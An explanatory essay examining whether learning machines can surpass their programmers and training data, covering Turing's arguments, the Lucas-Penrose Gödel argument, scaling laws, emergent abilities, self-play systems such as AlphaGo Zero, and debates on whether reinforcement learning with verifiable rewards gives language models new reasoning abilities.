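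High epiplexity also does not mean that a model has learned anything useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues themselves warn of this, and Li (2026) built an example in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*. One data set had elaborate, repetitive background patterns and few clues for the test task, while the other had simpler patterns and many clues. The repetitive data scored higher in all three runs on a measure meant to reflect total learned structure, but the model trained on the other data did better on the task in two of them.

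Li's score, however, rises as the model's lowest prediction error falls, so trivially predictable data would get an excellent score despite having hardly any epiplexity. The experiment supports the general warning but does not test epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed.

The direct tests so far are small. Su and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original paper, trained one model on each of five kinds of text. Models trained on text with higher estimated epiplexity tended to do better on other tasks, but the correlation of 0.88 is based on only five models. They then selected training text by its predicted epiplexity. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on ten tests from 42.2 to 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 for the best rival method. For a model about a tenth of that size, it beat the rival by 0.1 percentage points, which is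 less than the variation between runs.

### What a reward can convey

Turing noted that when a pupil is taught only by reward and punishment, the amount of information he receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In Shannon's terms, a signal with two possible values carries at most one bit, and only when both values are equally likely. A pupil who succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets about 0.08 bits per attempt on average, because he already expects most attempts to fail.

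Turing imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. If all 26 letters were equally likely, finding a text of a thousand letters would take about 4,700 yes-or-no answers. English is more predictable than that, so fewer would be enough, but the child would still be "very sore indeed". Turing concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments.

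Chatbot developers use a similar combination, first training a model to predict the next word and then training it with rewards. When the rewards begin, the model can already write many kinds of reply, so the rewards only have to make some of them more likely.

Turing's limit makes it harder to argue that trainers put a model's behaviour into it through rewards. A million verdicts of "good" or "bad" carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The trainers can't have specified more than that through their verdicts, so anything else in the model's behaviour must come from its other inputs or from computation.

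But the limit covers only what the teacher sends, and a pupil who can check its own work may need to receive very little. Su and colleagues trained a model to write practice text for another model and based its reward on how much the learner improved, without anyone judging the text. This improved the learner's performance on a set of language tasks, although it had already had ordinary training. AlphaZero had less help. Each game's result gave it at most 1.6 bits of information, and the computer worked out that result from the rules, so no person had to send it anything during training.

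## Does more computing power and data change what a machine can do?

Step 3 of the limit view is that neither a faster computer nor more data adds a new kind of operation. The mathematics behind this is sound. Turing explained that a digital computer jumps from one definite state to another, and that a table can list which state follows from each state and input. A second computer with enough storage and speed can imitate the first by looking up each step in the table. Turing called digital computers universal because they can imitate any machine of this kind. He concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new computing job.

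The condition about storage matters because a real computer has a fixed amount of it. Turing put the Manchester computer's storage at about 165,000 binary digits, which allows 2^165,000 different states, and no program can make it keep track of more. In this strict sense, a computer with more memory can do things that a smaller one can't, however long the smaller one runs. The limit view applies only to an idealised computer whose owners can add storage whenever it runs out.

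Step 3 is true of such a computer, but it also counts against the people who argue from it. If extra speed and memory leave the machine's nature unchanged, the first universal computer already had every power any later one will have. Turing used this against Lovelace's objection. He argued that if some machine with discrete states can think for itself, the Analytical Engine could too, because with enough storage and speed it could imitate that machine. He thought this argument had probably not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage, and added that they had no obligation "to claim all that could be claimed".

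If step 3 is correct, a failure by the computers of 1954 or 2019 doesn't prove that computers can't do the task, because those machines may only have lacked storage, speed or the right program. But once one computer succeeds, at any date, it follows that all of them could have done the task in principle.

### A modern model on Samuel's computer

Samuel's IBM 704 shows how far apart what a computer can do in principle and what it can do in practice can be. Just after IBM announced the machine, the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1954) reported that it took 84 millionths of a second to add two floating-point numbers and 204 to multiply them. Training a neural network takes roughly equal numbers of additions and multiplications, so the average operation would take 144 millionths of a second.

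Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, though it calls the figure imprecise. On a 704, that comes to

2.1 × 10^25 × 0.000144 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^21 seconds

or about 96 trillion years, some 7,000 times the age of the universe. If every operation were an addition, at about 12,000 a second, it would still take more than 50 trillion years. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, was about 24 times larger.

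| Job | Operations | Time on an IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| One training step of the courier model | 6 | 1 millisecond |
| One token from Llama 3.1 405B | 8 × 10^11 | 3.7 years |
| Training GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 96 trillion years |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2,300 trillion years |

The second row is about using a trained model, Llama 3.1 405B. This language model from Meta has 405 billion parameters and does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it produces. A 704 would need 74 years to compute a twenty-token reply, and the machine broke down about every eight hours. The parameters would fill nearly half a million reels of tape, and operators would have to mount all of them for every token.

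Still, someone who received those tapes in 1954 would have had a computer that could hold a conversation, though very slowly. Such a program exists for the 704 because the machine is universal. But nobody could have found the program then, because finding the parameters took about as much computation as using them to produce 47 trillion tokens. Computing power therefore determines which programs people can get by training.

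Turing expected that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a faster method, which led him to the idea of a child machine. At the same rate, sixty people would need about 300,000 years to write out Llama's parameters at 16 binary digits each, even if somebody told them what to write.

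The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis separate ability from computing power more sharply. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), they rank AI systems by what they can learn and point out that supercomputers a billion times faster than people are not intelligent. They put Samuel's 1952 checkers program at level 1, among the systems that follow rules. His later program, which corrected itself without a trainer, fits their description of level 3. An IBM 704 could run either kind of program, so the difference between the levels lies in the program, as Denning and Lewis say. But a program that learns may need far more computation to learn much, and they acknowledge this when they write that modern AI would not exist without the advances in computing.

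### Tasks that no program can do

Some tasks are impossible for any computer, whatever its size. For example, Robert Marks explains in Salvo's *Cannot Compute* that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever print the number 3.

Suppose someone has written a program called Oracle that can always determine whether a given program will ever print a 3. Another program, Contrary, uses Oracle to check whether Contrary itself will ever print a 3. If the answer is yes, Contrary stops without printing anything, and if the answer is no, it prints a 3. Either answer is wrong, so Oracle can't exist. The proof doesn't depend on the computer's speed or memory, so it applies to faster computers too.

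Marks is right that future computers will have the same limits as today's, but he then adds creativity, understanding and conscious experience to the list of things no computer can have. That step needs evidence that people can do something no program can. Asking whether a program will ever print a 3 doesn't provide it, because people can't always answer that question either. For example, a simple program could try the even numbers from 4 upwards and print a 3 if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it will ever print a 3 would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

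Marks argues that the conscious experience of tasting an orange is noncomputable because nobody can explain it to a man who has never been able to taste or smell. But the theorems on noncomputability apply to questions with definite answers, not to experiences that are hard to put into words. Even if he is right about taste, a machine that can't experience it may still win at chess. Marks himself writes that AI can do many things faster or better than a human can.

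Denning and Lewis also conclude that human intelligence may not be computable, but their reasons have little to do with computability theory. The first is that intelligence depends on the brain's structure and on how people interact. The second is that no machine had reached the upper levels of their scale by 2019. Here they infer a permanent limit from the failures of existing machines.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

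The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known attempt to show that people can do something no program can. *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could print out everything that follows from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

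1. Suppose a machine can establish exactly the truths of arithmetic that a certain mathematician can. What it prints are the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. If F includes simple arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a formula G which says, in effect, "F does not prove this formula".
3. If F proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which is what G denies. F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
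4. That is exactly what G says, so G is true, and the mathematician can see that it is.
5. She has established a truth that the machine can't. So the machine does not match her, and the same reasoning works against any other machine.

Lucas took this to prove that "minds cannot be explained as machines". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if he is right, nobody can build a machine with all human cognitive abilities, even in principle.

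The usual reply is that step 4 is too strong. The reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To assert G, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A system that captured everything she could ever establish would be enormously long, and she might not know whether it contained a contradiction. Gottlob Frege missed one in his own, far shorter system of logic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it in 1902. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection as soon as Lucas told him the argument, and Gödel did not think that his theorems alone ruled out a mechanical mind.

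Another philosopher, C. H. Whiteley, answered Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he makes it false. Everybody else can see that it is true and say so, but it would be odd to conclude that they have a kind of mind Lucas lacks.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a version in which the person reasons about himself. According to a summary quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, he supposes that a formal system F captures his reasoning. Since he knows that he is sound, meaning that he never accepts a false result, he knows that F is sound. F remains sound when he adds the assumption that he is F, so he knows that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true, although the system can't prove it. The difficulty is the claim that he knows he is sound. Mathematicians have published many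 proofs that turned out to be wrong, and even someone who always reasoned correctly would need grounds for being certain of it.

Turing discussed the general argument in 1950. He granted that people feel a certain superiority when a machine gives a wrong answer to one of these specially built questions, but he thought people give too many wrong answers themselves to be pleased about it. He also noted that each such triumph is over only one machine, so a person who outwits one might still be outdone by another.

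Even if Lucas is right, his conclusion would apply to every program, including one that a computer put together at random, because it compares programs with minds regardless of who wrote them. It therefore doesn't support the claim that a program can produce only what its programmers put in. A machine could still outplay its author at checkers or prove thousands of theorems that she never thought of. She would keep an advantage on one formula, the machine's Gödel sentence G. She could remove that advantage by giving the machine G as a new axiom, though the enlarged system would have a Gödel sentence of its own.

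### An atomic pile of critical size

Turing suggested early on that more of the same can make a difference in kind. He first compared a machine that is given an idea to a piano string struck by a hammer, which responds for a while and then falls silent. He then compared it to an atomic pile, an early type of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

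Suppose each neutron in a pile releases *k* new ones on average. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons altogether, counting the first. That makes 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *k* is 1.01, the total has no limit, and the thousandth round alone contains about 21,000 neutrons on average. A bigger pile has the same kind of atoms as a small one, and they split in the same way, but its *k* is higher because a smaller share of its neutrons escape through the surface before they hit an atom.

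Turing thought that most human minds are below critical size, meaning that an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply. A few people respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do that. He didn't claim to know, and he described comparisons like this one as "recitations tending to produce belief".

The comparison shows that step 3 doesn't rule out a change in kind, since a pile can reach critical size without gaining any new kind of operation. It doesn't show that computers have a critical size, and Turing didn't think they would need to be very large. He thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for his imitation game and that the machines of 1950 were probably already fast enough. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6,500 times that much storage, though a smaller model might be enough.

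### What scaling laws predict

Researchers have since measured what happens as language models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 of them for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and looked for a formula that would predict the average penalty on the next token from a model's size and the amount of text. This is the same penalty as in the example about the capital of Australia. They arrived at

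penalty = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Formulas of this kind are known as scaling laws. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and the 1.69 stays whatever anyone does. It stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, since nobody can always guess the next word that somebody else will write.

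The team also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, *N*^0.34 is about 4,868 and *D*^0.28 is about 2,517, so the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The table compares this size with others. The first row describes Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that took about as much computation to train.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Predicted penalty |
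|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.993 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.891 |
| No limit | 1.4 trillion | 1.853 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.690 |

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, although it was a quarter of the size. The exact constants in the fitted scaling law are less certain. When Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit in 2024, they got different values, including a loss floor nearer 1.82.

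These numbers seem at first to support the limit view. Going from the second row to the fifth takes a hundred times as much computation but lowers the penalty by only 0.12. On a typical guess, the probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 14 per cent to about 16 per cent. Nothing in the formula suggests a critical size.

But a model can improve greatly on a few tokens while its average penalty over all tokens barely changes. Suppose that one token in a hundred is the answer to a sum, and that a model learns to add, raising the probability it assigns to the right answer from 0.7 per cent to 90 per cent. Its penalty on those tokens drops from about 5 to about 0.1, but its average penalty drops by only 0.05.

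Test scores are therefore better evidence of ability than the penalty is, and they do rise with computation. Epoch AI calls training computation a useful proxy for what a model can do. The connection is close enough that when a developer keeps the amount of computation secret, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's test scores. For models whose training computation was known, the estimate was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the larger errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much computation, so better methods can evidently substitute for some computation.

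According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, headlines in the autumn of 2024 declared scaling dead, and the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the following February, which many people found disappointing, seemed to confirm it. But developers kept building larger models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to its report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, data centres already under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations. That is 20 to 600 times the size of Grok 4's training run.

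### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues claimed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that larger models have some "emergent" abilities that smaller ones lack, so nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost none of the problems right, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

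A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the scoring. If a sum's answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of correct answers rises from 3 per cent to 17, 59 and 95. When only whole answers are marked, the model seems to learn to add suddenly, even though its accuracy on each digit has improved steadily. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests had appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

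This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A shopkeeper can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct. In the network that learned to add modulo 113, test accuracy did jump late in training, although the method behind it had been developing for thousands of passes.

Research in 2025 complicated both accounts. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeatedly trained small transformers on artificial tasks, such as counting, changing only the random seed. At some sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the general skill and one that largely failed. The share of successes changed gradually with size. Most researchers can afford to train only one model of each size, so whether they see a sudden jump or a smooth rise may depend on luck. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho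 reviewed earlier results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

Whether abilities arrive suddenly matters to forecasters but makes little difference to the limit view. Gradual improvement can also take a machine from getting almost every sum wrong to getting almost every sum right, and the instructions are still multiplications and additions either way.

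### What only data can supply

Because of the data processing inequality, more computation can't replace data on every question. Computation was enough to solve checkers, where the answer followed from the rules. But yesterday's temperature doesn't follow from any rules people could write down, so somebody or something has to measure it. Similarly, in the scaling table, even a model of unlimited size can't get its loss below 1.853 with 1.4 trillion tokens, and only more text will lower it further.

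The supply of text is finite. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, though the figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trends of the time continued. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of which earlier Qwen models had written.

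Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over a text were almost as good as new text. After that, each pass helped less, until more passes did not help at all.

Hoffmann's formula suggests that running out of text would matter less than one might expect. With 300 trillion tokens and no limit on model size, the predicted penalty is about 1.73, only 0.04 above the floor. The exact figure deserves little trust because it extrapolates far beyond anything the team measured. But a model near the floor would predict human text about as well as anything can, and training it on more text of the same kind would improve its predictions little on average. People who hold the data-limit view could take this as a numerical statement of their case.

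### The bitter lesson

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems with rewards), wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of the subject into their programs. He argued that this was satisfying and helped for a while, but that simpler methods that could use more computation, namely search and learning, eventually overtook it each time. He wanted machines "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

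If Sutton is right about the history, that history is a problem for step 4 of the limit view. A machine that only gives back what its programmers put in should do best when they put in as much expertise as possible, but in his examples the programs with the most expertise lost. A defender can fairly answer that the winners' programmers put in something better, a good method of search or learning. That answer is also a reason not to read Sutton's essay as saying that computation is enough by itself. Somebody still has to write a program that can use the scale. The courier model would never learn about the three minutes lost at the door, however much computing power it had.

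Sutton did not see the success of language models as proof of the bitter lesson, though many people did. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he pointed out that these models use enormous amounts of human knowledge as well as computation, and his essay had warned against relying on human knowledge. He said that they learn to imitate what people say and then get no feedback from the world on whether they were right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel replied that imitation might still give such systems a useful starting point. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published earlier that year, Sutton and David Silver had argued that developers had used up, or soon would, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. In his view, training a bigger model on more of the same text brings its output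 closer to what people would have written, but improving it further requires a different source of correction.

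## Can a learner outperform the people whose data it learned from?

Even a model that only imitates the people in its data can outperform them if they make different mistakes from one another. This contradicts the data-limit view, which holds that a model can't do better than those people.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 per cent of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2 per cent of the time. Someone who always follows the majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any single adviser. With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

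A majority vote cannot correct mistakes that all the advisers share. Suppose they all studied one textbook that is wrong on 30 per cent of the questions, and they all repeat its errors. On the other questions each adviser is right six times out of seven, so each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of 101 is right only about 70 per cent of the time, and adding a thousand more advisers would not help.

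A language model trained on the advisers' answers learns how often they give each one. If it answers at random in those proportions, it is right 60 per cent of the time, as they are. If it always gives the most likely answer, it in effect takes a vote. A setting called temperature moves the model between these two behaviours. At temperature *T*, the computer raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent stay the same at temperature 1, become 69 and 31 at 0.5, and become 98 and 2 at 0.1. If 80 texts in 100 name Sydney as the capital of Australia, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of that mistake to 94 per cent.

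### A chess player made from weaker ones

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers to continue the written records of human games from lichess.org. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker levels. A model lost the game if it failed five times to produce a legal move.

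At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The model capped at 1000 was probably nearer 1450, but even with a 450-point lead it should score more than 90% of the points against a player rated 1000. At temperature 1, neither model beat its cap. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simplified setting no model can do so at that temperature, because a model that picks each option as often as the experts do gets their average score, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

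Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some positions. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. A weak player can play sensibly for twenty moves and then lose the queen, but different players blunder in different ways, so the sensible move is usually the most common one.

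The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. The researchers think its data were not varied enough. Of the three sets of games, the one with the highest rating cap had the least varied moves in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. If so, 1500 players share many of their remaining weaknesses, and voting can't remove those. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study tested only three caps.

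A vote can also combine experts who know different things. Ten players might each know the right move in a different tenth of all positions and otherwise pick at random from 30 legal moves. Each player would find the right move only 13 per cent of the time. But in any position, one player knows the move and the other nine guess, so on average the right move gets 13 per cent of the choices and every other move gets 3 per cent. A model that always plays the most common choice would be right every time.

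The chess result meets one of the conditions for giving up the data-limit view. The model played better than the best players in its data, and it was judged on winning games, not on matching the records. Defenders of the view can still make a weaker claim, that the model removed the players' errors without adding any ideas of its own. The researchers accept this, and write that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could have devised.

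### Stronger students of weaker teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models (the students) on answers from smaller, less capable ones (the teachers), mistakes included. GPT-4 learned from a model about as good as GPT-2, released four years earlier, and came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. The team achieved this by changing the training objective so that the student could keep its confident answers when the teacher disagreed. Students outperformed their teachers by much less when they were trained to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

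The student could beat its teacher because it had already learned most of what it needed from its earlier training text, and the teacher's answers mainly showed it which task to do. Its knowledge did not necessarily exceed that of the people who wrote that text, so this result is weaker evidence against the data-limit view than the chess experiment.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out mathematically some of the conditions under which a student can outperform its teacher. The teacher has to be reasonably good, and training must not go on too long, because the student will eventually learn to copy the teacher's errors. In one setting, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree.

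### Learning with no human examples

The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. Silver and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It started with random weights and improved by repeating this loop:

1. The network receives a board position. It gives each legal move a probability and estimates which side will win.
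2. A search explores lines of play from that position, guided by the network. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these explorations per move. The moves that the search visits most often tend to be better than the network's first suggestions.
3. The program chooses a move according to the number of visits, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
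4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
5. If the new network beats the best previous one in at least 55 per cent of their test games, it plays the next round of training games.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the search makes 160, 1,360 and 80 of its 1,600 visits to them. Those are 10, 85 and 5 per cent of the visits, so training makes the network favour the second move. In a similar position later, the search can start from this better guess and find an even better move. Samuel's Alpha also learned from looking ahead, but it needed his list of features, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned its own.

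After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against leading professionals.

The team also trained a network of the same design on human experts' games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of training. If human play had been the limit, the network that predicted it more accurately should have been stronger.

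AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, and later beat it in a 1,000-game match with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws.

A defender of the limit view can still say that the programmers put in everything that determined the result. The data-limit view is harder to defend, because the data contained no human games for the program to copy.

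Self-play also has blind spots. In 2022, researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program trained mainly through self-play. The new program eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any person. A human player then learned one of its tricks, which involves surrounding a group of stones, and used it to beat several top programs. When a network plays itself, both sides have the same weakness, so the games may never expose it.

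### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton generalised from results like these. They doubt that imitation alone will let a system outperform people. A system that learns from the results of its own actions can go further, and it doesn't run out of data, because a better player creates harder games for itself.

Silver and Sutton object to human ratings for a similar reason. A rater who judges a plan without trying it will mark down a good plan that looks strange, so the system can't learn to make good plans that its raters don't appreciate. They want rewards to come from consequences, such as a student's exam results or the heart rate of someone who has asked for help getting fit.

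Silver and Sutton also discuss a problem much like that of the model trained on pre-Copernican astronomy. A system that learned to reason from the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. To get further, either system would have to make predictions, test them and revise its principles. Silver and Sutton therefore largely agree with the data-limit view about imitation, but they deny that machines have to learn only by imitation.

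The best examples come from games and formal mathematics, where mistakes do almost no harm. A program can lose a million games of Go in a day, but an automatic tutor that tries a bad method can waste a year of a student's time and learn from only that one student.

### Rewards from an automatic check

Since about 2024, developers have trained language models in a way that resembles AlphaZero's training, usually on mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. Because the reward comes from an automatic check, researchers call it a verifiable reward.

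In a common version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Training adjusts the probability of each answer according to how far its score is from the average for that problem, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If one answer in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer gets a push of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so there is no push. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from one of the problems it most needs to learn from.

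To find out whether such training gives a model new abilities, researchers use a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* each time,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of getting at least one correct answer is 2 per cent with one attempt (pass@1), about 73 per cent with 64 (pass@64) and about 99 per cent with 256 (pass@256). A high pass@256 with a low pass@1 means that the model can produce the right answer but rarely does.

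Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16 per cent, and its average pass@256 is over 99 per cent. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent but leaves it unable to solve the second, average pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and average pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

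### Sharper, but perhaps not wider

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. They compared each trained model with its base model, meaning the model as it was before this training. These are the scores, in per cent, of a model with about seven billion parameters on competition problems that it had not trained on:

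| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On one mathematics contest with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 within the allowed attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. They also checked whether lucky guesses had inflated the base model's score. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved, at least one attempt had sound reasoning.

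One proposed reason language models might differ from AlphaGo Zero is that there are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves. A model that wrote at random would practically never earn a reward, so it has to start from what it learned from human text, but then most of its attempts stay close to that text.

Some newer results agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. But when the researchers continued training past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30 to about 41 per cent, which they consider a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning.

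Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, claims to settle the question with a theorem. In Liu's model, training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies. Since the probabilities add up to one, making one strategy more likely makes another less likely. If each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, success on some problem must fall. Liu concludes from this, and from a further assumption about the hardest problems, that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". The theorem may explain why pass@256 falls. But it assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show whether training ever produces a new one.

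### Problems the base model could not solve

*ProRL* (2025), a study from Nvidia, reported that training for much longer and on more varied tasks expanded what a model could solve. The clearest gains were on tasks where the base model did badly, such as puzzles with letters arranged in a grid. *BroRL* (2025) proposed more attempts per problem as another way to get more improvement from such training.

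In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles that the model could not have seen in training. They invented the puzzles, and a programming language for solving them, for Manufactoria, an old browser game about factories that sort robots. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion parameters failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary training didn't help because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, which raised the success rate slightly above zero. When they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, the success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

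Nobody had shown the model a solution, though people had written the tests and decided when to give partial credit. This is hard to explain as sharpening alone, but the same team found that models still did badly on problems that required an approach quite different from the ones used in training. In similar tests in mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

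Both sides may be right about different problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models first trained on problems that take two to ten arithmetic operations. Rewarding them for solving more problems of that length raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Rewarding them for solving problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could already solve sometimes, raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent on harder problems. Starting with much longer problems did not work. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that the studies that found no new ability had tested kinds of mathematics and code that the models' earlier training already covered well.

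The distinction between sharpening existing skills and gaining new ones also depends on how many steps a problem takes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes 40 steps about once in 7,500 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

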